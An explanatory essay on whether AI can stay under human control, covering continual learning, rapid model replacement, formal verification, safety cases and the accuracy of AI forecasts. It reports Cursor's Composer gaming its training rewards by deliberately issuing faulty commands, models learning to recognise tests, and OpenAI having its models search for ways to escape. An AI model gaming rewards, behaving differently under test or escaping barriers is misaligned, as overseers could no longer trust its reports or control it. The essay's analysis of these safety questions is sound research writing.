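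If each agent that adopts such a tip leads an average of 0.8 others to adopt it, the tip stops spreading after reaching about five agents. If the average is 1.2, about 225 agents will have adopted it after twenty rounds, and the total keeps growing. A developer can learn little about which case applies by testing one agent on its own. Copies of the same frozen model are also likely to respond to the tip in the same way, so freezing can make a shared error more uniform. The agents that acted together in July 2026 showed that the danger is real.

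### A new leader every seven weeks

Freezing a model also keeps it the same only until its developer replaces it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a capability index and has identified which model led it at each point. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. The leading model then changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held the position for about seven weeks.

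At that rate, there would be about 150 leading models over twenty years. Each would need new assurance, because test results for the previous model don't carry over. A safety review that took two months would usually finish after another model had taken the lead.

If each of the 150 reviews independently has a 1% chance of missing a serious fault, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{150}$, or 78%. For a 90% chance that none does in twenty years, each review's failure rate could be at most about 1 in 1,400. A missed fault need not cause a loss of control, and reviewers may improve with practice. But anyone optimistic about the next thirty years has to trust the process that approves new models far more than any particular model.

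The figure of 150 could be too high or too low. Epoch AI counts even a tiny improvement as a change of leader, so some of the 17 changes may be noise. But a model can be dangerous without leading the index, which covers 168 models released since January 2023.

### Learning while in use

Continual learning would weaken the assumption further, because the parameters would change from experience while the system was in use. Work in 2025 and 2026 has made this more plausible, mostly in small models. In November 2025, Google researchers published Nested Learning, a design in which some parameters change quickly and others slowly, so that new material overwrites less of the old. They demonstrated it on models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less".

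S&P Global (2026) describes Nvidia research on a model that updates its parameters while it reads a long text. In October 2026, the Google researchers Behrouz and Mirrokni described a "sleep" method (explained in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*). With this method, a model holds new information in short-term memory during use. At scheduled times it stops taking input, moves that information into previously unused long-term parameters, and practises on examples it has generated. The model learned to translate one new language after another while losing almost none of its ability in the earlier ones.

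Models can also edit parameters directly. In November 2026, a team that included MIT researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, had changed 0.016% of a small model's parameters and raised that model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Two weeks later, another American team reported that a model with 27 billion parameters had rewritten some of its own parameters. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model's best edit raised its accuracy on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original parameters, so the gains did not build on each other, and nobody is known to have replicated the result. The researchers want a person to approve every model edited this way. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University cautions that Astra could probably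 make its edits only because it had been trained on earlier experiments by people.

Liu and colleagues tried to combine learning with the benefits of freezing. Companies often compress a model by rounding each parameter to one of sixteen values. Their method changes each parameter so slightly that it still rounds to the same value, so rounding always recovers the released file exactly. In published models, the method stored 83% to 99% of a set of new facts. An operator can remove the new knowledge by subtracting the update. However, over six batches of facts, the amount the model learned from a new batch fell by about half. Liu and colleagues say the original safety tests don't carry over to the updated model, because it behaves differently.

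### A new version every five hours

One commercial product already updates its parameters from use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that the company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from real sessions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the parameters. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if there are no significant regressions. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

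Composer does not change during a conversation, and every version is tested, so this is very fast replacement rather than full continual learning. But it leaves little time to test each version. A release every five hours would mean about 1,750 versions a year. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence requires 46,000 tests without a failure. If each test took five hours, finishing them before the next release would require 46,000 machines running the whole time.

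The training also taught Composer to cheat. Cursor discarded examples in which the model issued a faulty command, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by deliberately issuing one when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. Engineers caught both problems and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test is to game. That is true of faults users notice, but few would complain about a security hole they couldn't see.

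### What would become of safety tests

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a model that learned from its users could become unsafe without anyone attacking it. Some users will respond to a refusal by saying they are security professionals, and many will be telling the truth. If the model learns from user satisfaction, it will gradually refuse fewer requests. It might also learn hacking techniques from legitimate discussions, or learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them.

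Small changes can add up without failing any single check. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time, and each update reduces that rate by one thousandth of its current value. A comparison with the previous version would show almost no change, but after 1,750 updates the model would refuse only 17% of the time. The developer would notice the decline if it compared every version with the original. This is the idea behind the initiative's proposed "drift bounds", which would require a model to be tested again if it moves too far from its tested state. But if the model also learns from the tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

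The initiative wants researchers to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but the tools for this don't exist yet. It also considers memory much easier to correct than parameters, because an operator can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network. The difference seems smaller than that. Deleting the note about the paper supplier would achieve nothing once the agent had merged it into another note, and Liu and colleagues' updates can be subtracted exactly.

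Experts disagree about when continual learning will arrive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that it was a major bottleneck and would not be solved within the next few years. Two months later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that it was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought it was three to five big papers away. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's article still described continual learning in leading models as "pretty far" off by the standards of AI timelines. Demonstrations since then have not shown a leading general-purpose model learning continuously from its users.

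Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubts that a breakthrough is necessary. He expects that scaling up today's systems, with their long contexts and stored notes, will be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. If he is right, the parameters could stay frozen for decades while the systems built on them keep learning.

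## Can anyone prove that a system will stay within its bounds?

Tests cover only the inputs somebody tries, and developers have to repeat them for every new version. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification for every input the specification covers, including inputs no tester would think of. Engineers have such proofs for small neural networks and some carefully built conventional programs. Nobody has proved that a general-purpose agent will stay within its bounds, and some researchers argue that nobody ever will.

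### What a proof needs

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a lift never moves with its doors open. She writes that requirement in exact terms, and this is the specification. She also needs a mathematical model of the lift and its surroundings, including the controller's program and some facts about the hardware, such as that the door sensor reports "open" whenever the gap exceeds a centimetre. The proof shows that the lift in the model can never reach a state that violates the specification.

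The proof assumes that the sensor works, so if dust covers the sensor, the real lift may move with its doors open even though the proof contains no mistake.

In 2009 Australian researchers completed a correctness proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that decides what other programs may access). The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years, and assumed that the hardware works as documented. Five years later another team showed that repeatedly reading one row of a common memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps what a program wrote there doesn't cover a computer with such chips.

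### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is in one way easier to verify than a lift, because it is already a mathematical object. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with two inputs and two such units:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad 0 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1$$

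If the inputs are 0.9 and 0.2, the first unit gives 0.7 and the second gives 0, so *y* is 0.7. Swapping the inputs swaps the units' outputs and leaves *y* the same. The output is the distance between the two inputs, so it always lies between 0 and 1. A specification that *y* must never exceed 1.5 therefore holds.

A person can see this at a glance, but a verification tool needs a method that also works on networks too complex to understand by inspection. The simplest is to pass ranges through the network instead of numbers. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each unit's output is between 0 and 1, and the sum is between 0 and 2. This range is sound, which means that it contains every output that can occur. But it is loose, because the method doesn't account for the fact that the two units are never positive at the same time. The range includes *y* = 1.8, so the tool can't prove the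 specification.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, the second unit gives 0 and *y* is at most 1. By symmetry, the same limit holds in the opposite case, so *y* is at most 1 for every input. But each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce more than a million billion.

Another remedy is to keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never exceeds (*z* + 1)/2, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. Using that line for both units gives

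$$y \le \frac{(x_1 - x_2) + 1}{2} + \frac{(x_2 - x_1) + 1}{2} = 1$$

The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact without any splitting. Straight lines rarely fit this well in a larger network, so the best tools combine them with splitting.

The ranges can quickly get looser as a network gets deeper. Suppose the output of this network feeds both inputs of an identical one. The second network subtracts a number from itself, so its true output is always 0, but simple ranges give 0 to 4. In a chain of ten such networks, they give 0 to 1,024 for the last, whose output is still always 0. Better methods avoid this failure, but probably no method is both exact and fast on every network. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which in practice means that every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

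### What the best tools can handle

Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams entered in July 2026. Each problem consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The competition included 3,618 problems and 553 networks, which ranged from about 100 to 138 million parameters.

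The largest network in the competition was an image classifier, whose benchmark had 18 problems and a total time limit of six hours. Someone proposed this network as a challenge, and its inclusion does not mean that a tool solved it. A language model with a trillion parameters is more than 7,000 times larger than this classifier. The competition's benchmark on classifying sentences used a network of about 4,000 parameters.

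The scope of the specifications matters as much as the size of the networks. One set of 45 networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, comes from a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. These networks have only five inputs, so a specification can cover a whole region of flight situations. For image classifiers, a typical specification is that one photograph keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, so a proof about one photograph of a stop sign doesn't guarantee that the network will label the next one correctly.

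Even at this scale, the mathematical model differs slightly from the real system. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers. Because of this, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026, but they acknowledge that different software may still give different results in borderline cases. One team has a method that works better on large networks, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

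### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes proving things about the effects of an AI's actions rather than about the inside of an enormous network. It calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, which people can inspect (unlike the internal world model LeCun wants machines to learn). The verifier has to produce a proof that others can check. The guarantee may be a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million.

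On a power grid, for example, an AI system might propose a schedule for the power stations, together with a proof that the grid's frequency will stay within half a hertz of 50 hertz. A small, simple program would check the proof, and a cruder backup controller would take over if the proof failed. Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one may take great ingenuity, because each step has to follow a fixed rule. The operators therefore wouldn't have to trust or understand the AI, and a replacement model would have to satisfy the same checker.

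The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its director. The programme has aimed at demonstrations in limited fields such as energy and transport. It is still a research effort and does not safeguard any leading general-purpose model. In January 2026, Dalrymple told the *Guardian* that the science needed to rely on advanced systems was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing was to control and limit the damage.

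### What nobody can write down

The usual objection is that nobody can write the specification or the world model for an agent that does general work. An AI that runs a power grid, for example, could keep the frequency steady by cutting off a hospital. Its designers can forbid that, but they then need another rule for patients who use breathing machines at home. For one grid, the list of prohibitions may eventually become good enough. Harm in general has no formula, because it depends on things people disagree about and things nobody has thought of yet.

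The world model is no easier. An agent that designs molecules needs a model of the human body, and one that sends emails needs a model of how people respond to them. Any gap in such a model limits what the proof is worth:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \text{model right}) + P(\text{model wrong})$$

Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million a year, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. The overall guarantee is then slightly worse than 1 in 100, and making the proof's limit a thousand times stricter would barely change that figure. Dalrymple and his co-authors want world models to include their own uncertainty and to err on the side of caution. That helps with known uncertainties, but it is hard to put a bound on the risk from a route to harm that nobody has imagined.

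### Proofs about gates and programs

Defenders of formal methods can reply that engineers should prove narrower claims. For example, the small firm whose agent paid a fraudulent £4,800 bill after its notes had drifted could put a small program between the agent and the bank, and prove that no payment over £500 goes through without the manager's signature. The program would have stopped the fraudulent payment. Its specification is exact, and the proof would hold whatever the agent's notes contained and whichever version of the model the firm was using.

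It would not stop ten payments of £480 unless somebody had also thought to set a daily limit. Such gates also work best on actions that a computer can recognise, such as payments, deleted files or connections to another machine. A gate can count an agent's emails but can't detect whether one of them will persuade an employee to do something foolish. Within those limits, this seems to me the strongest part of the case for verification, because people only have to restrict what an agent can reach, which is an ordinary task, instead of attempting the hopeless one of describing everything it might do.

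Software written by AI is another promising target for proof. seL4's proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, and few companies would pay for that. If AI systems can write programs and proofs together, the price could fall a lot, and a small checker would still catch a bad proof. There is some evidence that AI systems have skill in this area. Ladner and colleagues list a tool called Vibecheck, which came second out of thirteen after a team at Stony Brook University created it in two months using the programming agent Claude Code.

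Entrants in the competition don't have to prove that their verification tools are correct. The organisers generally don't know the right answers beforehand, so if a tool wrongly reports that a network is safe, they find out only when another tool produces a counterexample. Someone who relies on AI-written verifiers for a critical system would want each result to come with a proof that a simpler program can check.

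### Arguments that control is impossible

Some researchers believe that mathematics rules out such guarantees for advanced AI. Their arguments build on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as never outputting a forbidden command. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has that property.

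Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To contain a superintelligent machine, people need a procedure that determines whether running a given program would harm humans.
2. The procedure must work for every program, because such a machine could run any program.
3. Take any harmless program *T* and build a new one that first runs *T* and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
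4. The new program harms people exactly when *T* stops, so the procedure would also reveal whether *T* stops.
5. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program, so the procedure in the first premise can't exist.

The logic is valid, but the first two premises set a stricter standard than containment requires. A checker can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and the operator can run only the programs it has shown to be safe. It would approve a program that counts down from ten and stops, but reject one that runs until it finds a counterexample to some unproved conjecture, even though that program might be harmless. No theorem rules out such a checker, which is sound but loose, like the simple ranges for the small network.

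Programmers use this freedom all the time. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth competition between tools that automatically verify particular programs. Undecidability means that each tool will fail on some programs, but the tools can still succeed on others, especially those written to be easy to verify.

The theorems also don't apply directly to a single pass through a neural network, which takes a fixed number of steps and always ends. They do apply once an agent can write and run any program. An operator could then require a proof that each program will stay within its bounds, but this would mean rejecting many useful programs.

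The impossibility results do rule out a universal scanner that could take any AI system and correctly determine whether it is safe. This matters because companies build today's leading models to perform well, not to be provable. The reply to Alfonseca and colleagues therefore gives optimists reason to think that proof is possible, but not that it is likely. It helps them only if companies accept designs, or at least enclosures, simple enough to verify, even though rivals may be selling something more capable without a proof.

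### Yampolskiy's worst case

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) concludes from evidence in several fields that full control of advanced AI is impossible, and that people can hope at best for "safer AI". He notes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in a solution, and that nobody has shown that the problem of controlling superintelligence is solvable. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, because he expects people to face it eventually and to get only one chance. He rejects the idea of partial safety where extinction is possible.

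The lack of a proof is a fair objection to anyone who treats control as certain, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes a warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it.

The argument is weaker when it moves from the worst case to AI in general. Somebody who could control a self-improving superintelligence could presumably control simpler systems, but failing at the hardest case doesn't show that the easier ones are impossible. Yampolskiy accepts that engineers can fully verify a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. He leaves the cases between these extremes for future work, and they may include many systems of the next few decades.

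Yampolskiy also sets a standard of complete safety, whereas forecasters estimate how long control is likely to last. If the risk of permanently losing control is 0.1% a year, the chance of losing it is 3% over thirty years and 63% over a thousand. So Yampolskiy could be right that control can't last forever, and someone who predicted decades of it could also be right. But this requires the yearly risk to be that low, and no theorem establishes what the risk is.

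### What a safety case must argue

Developers who can't prove that a system is safe may still be able to make a safety case, which uses evidence to argue that the system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. The context matters because a safety case for a museum chatbot would not show that the same model is safe with access to a bank.

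Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapt the method to catastrophic risks from AI. The developer first describes everything that will be in use, including the models, the other software and the people who review flagged outputs. The developer then lists concrete outcomes to rule out, such as "the model's parameters leave the server", and gives reasons to believe any assumptions about the setting. Finally, the developer argues that the parts are unlikely to cause such an outcome, either alone or together. The overall probability has to stay below a stated threshold, such as 0.1%, for a stated period.

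Four kinds of argument can support these claims:

| Argument | Claim | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | It fails at suitable test tasks even after training on them, and the testers have not overlooked an easier route |
| Control | It could not cause one under the restrictions in place | Testers who assume the worst of the system and its users cannot get round the restrictions |
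| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but will not | It behaves well in reliable tests and will continue to do so in real use |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe | The advisers are honest and judge at least as well as human decision-makers |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on arguments further down the table as AI grows more powerful. An inability argument no longer works once the system has the ability. A control argument can use formal proofs, and the verified payment gate would be good evidence for one. Trustworthiness is harder to support, since rare inputs and evaluation awareness can make good test results misleading. Clymer and colleagues rate sixteen example arguments, and none gets the top score for all three of practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems.

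In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says that when his team tried to write a safety case for a real model, they ended up with a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. For each of nine routes to harm, they wrote a couple of pages on why the evidence suggested a low risk.

If a team could limit the chance of catastrophe from each of nine routes to 0.01%, the total would be at most 0.09%, just under Clymer and colleagues' example threshold. That total would leave out any route nobody had listed. Even a correct total applies only to one system for one period, so the risks add up as new models replace old ones. Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous.

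### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to complete "structured safety documentation" before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model (one of the most capable). Most safety cases concern deployment, which is too late to prevent harm during training. OpenAI describes a full safety case as an aspiration and acknowledges that one is hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody planned.

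The documentation would cover the training, the barriers around the model and the monitoring of its behaviour. 卜's Chinese report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the decision would be made. A colleague from outside the training team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress.

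The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company, and the people with a veto all work for the developer. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the list but does not think completing every item would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the habit of listing risks one by one, and wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even when a barrier stops it. This last suggestion is a good one, because blocked attempts show that the barrier worked but are still evidence against a claim that the model is trustworthy.

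By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The process includes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape. The strength of this control argument depends on those models being at least as good at escaping as the model in training.

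Two days earlier OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the choice of assessors but points out that they will get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

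*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers could raise these limits only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Showing this is much easier than proving what the model will do, but it may still be difficult, since OpenAI had reported in September that its newest model's written reasoning was harder to monitor.

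## How accurate were earlier forecasts of the pace of AI?

How soon developers will need working safeguards depends on how fast AI improves. The White House committee of 2016, Boden and Borella expected people to stay in charge mainly because they expected capability to grow slowly, so their case is weaker if forecasters have regularly underestimated AI. Warnings that control will fail within years are less credible if the people making them have regularly overestimated it. Both errors are common. The biggest recent errors in forecasting results on tests of ability have mostly been underestimates, but progress has been slower than predicted in robots and self-driving cars, and slower than one well-known scenario described.

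The Brier score measures such mistakes, and lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 5% chance scores 0.9025 (0.95 squared) if it happens. Someone who said 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better to say 50% every time. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty.

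### What researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Their combined forecasts gave even odds that AI would outdo people at translating by 2024, writing school essays by 2026, driving trucks by 2027, doing shop work by 2031 and writing bestselling books by 2049. The researchers expected 20 of 32 such milestones within ten years, soon enough for others to check their judgement.

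Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, compared the forecasts for narrow tasks with what AI systems had publicly achieved. By his count, the experts had expected nine milestones by then, and ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.19 in one version of his analysis and 0.21 in another, a little better than forecasting 50% every time. To check for a general bias, he also tried making every predicted wait 1.5 times longer or shorter, and both changes made the score worse.

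This is good evidence against the idea that AI researchers always underestimate AI. But Levermore published on 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, and he could only judge milestones that were due by then or had come early. In a LessWrong discussion of the scoring, he later wrote that he thought GPT-4 met the criteria for what seems to be the essay milestone, though he had not looked in depth. If he was right, that milestone was met about three years before the date the experts had forecast.

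### Dates that moved both ways

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues compared the forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that the dates had moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three. This seems odd, since ChatGPT was released during this period.

The survey's design may partly explain why some dates moved later. The researchers kept all the old tasks, including any that AI might already have mastered, and respondents could only give dates from 2023 onwards. A task that the 2016 respondents expected by 2020 would therefore get a later date even if a model had done it in 2019. Respondents were probably also disappointed by AI's progress. The dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons moved later too, and all three jobs involve physical work.

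Respondents to the 2016 survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, so it moved only one year closer over the first six years, then 13 years closer between the last two surveys. Forecasters should change their minds when they get new information, but the size of the change shows how much had surprised them. Anyone who had used the 2022 date to predict decades of human control would have had to cut the remaining time by about a third a little over a year later.

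Some of the 2023 forecasts can already be checked. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI system could download a published language model and retrain it to score better on a chosen test, with no human help beyond a one-sentence instruction. The agents that repaired faults in small language models in 2026 did much the same thing, though with more detailed instructions.

### The tournament of 2022

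The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part from June to October 2022. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the contest's 172 questions had answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later happened. Three of the results were on tests, namely MATH (a set of competition problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The penalties treat each probability as a yes-or-no forecast.

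| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Brier penalty | Experts' probability | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |

The average penalty was 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, so both groups would have done much better by saying 50% each time. The superforecasters' probabilities imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of this combination of results, but only if the four results were independent, which they were not. All four depended on progress in language models, so anyone who underestimated that progress was likely to miss all of them. The misses were therefore closer to one large mistake than to four.

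The same people overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters had predicted. The participants were therefore not too cautious about all new technology, and adjusting all their forecasts toward faster progress would have made some of them worse.

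Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but still did not beat the trend rule.

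### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

Forecasters who had seen these surprises still underestimated some later results. From 20 November to 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey, about five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

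But the test had only 15 hard problems. A score of 14% means about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. According to a comment below the institute's article, four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two that no earlier model had. The experts guessed too low, but a few problems on a small test are weak evidence about the speed of AI progress in general.

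Another forecast concerned the 80% time horizon, which the research organisation METR defines as the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes successfully 80% of the time. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The time horizon had risen by more than four fifths of the expected increase in 18 days, though the speed of that rise reflects when METR added the model more than how fast AI improved in those days.

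### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

These results might only show that the panels contained too many cautious people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people with the opposite outlook. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave it at least a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were fairly accurate:

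| Test | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: ordinary computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest error was in forecasting AI's hacking ability. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years predicted a score 20 points too low. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect that transformation to take decades, also admit underestimating how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. This error matters more for control than an equal error in mathematics would, because hacking is the most obvious way for an agent to get past the barriers around it.

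Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on these tests than those who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's scores well and still be wrong about when AI will match people at everything, or what will follow.

The forecasters were less accurate outside the tests. Although they were AI enthusiasts, they underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

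### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Many early predictions of rapid progress in AI failed badly. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years later than they had predicted. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, thought the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

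Simon and Minsky knew the technology as well as anyone at the time, but they seem to have assumed that the remaining problems were like the ones they had already solved. Their failed forecasts are a reason to distrust confident dates from people in the field today, but not a reason to expect the same delay again, because forecasters now have years of measured trends to work from.

The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues. *AI 2027* describes AI taking over programming, then AI research, and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He adds that more detailed scenarios are less likely to come true, so it would be unfair to count every missed detail as a failed forecast.

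*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The average across all 15 individual predictions was higher, at 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the project preferred to average by category. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly exceeded the prediction ($20 billion against $18 billion), while AI sped up AI research less than the project had expected.

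The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 in the scenario but reached only 74.5% in reality. Flaws in the test may explain some of that gap. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them (about 16% of the whole test) had faulty checks that reject correct answers.

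At 65% of the original pace, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would move the rise to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. An error of a third is large, but the original forecast was so short that correcting it delays the predicted trouble by only a few years, not decades.

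The forecasting website Metaculus also has a community forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a set list of tests. Within a year, the forecast moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028, so the expected wait grew longer. Neither date has arrived, so the earlier forecast could still prove right. The change may also partly reflect doubts about the tests, since someone has to run them on one system before the question can be settled.

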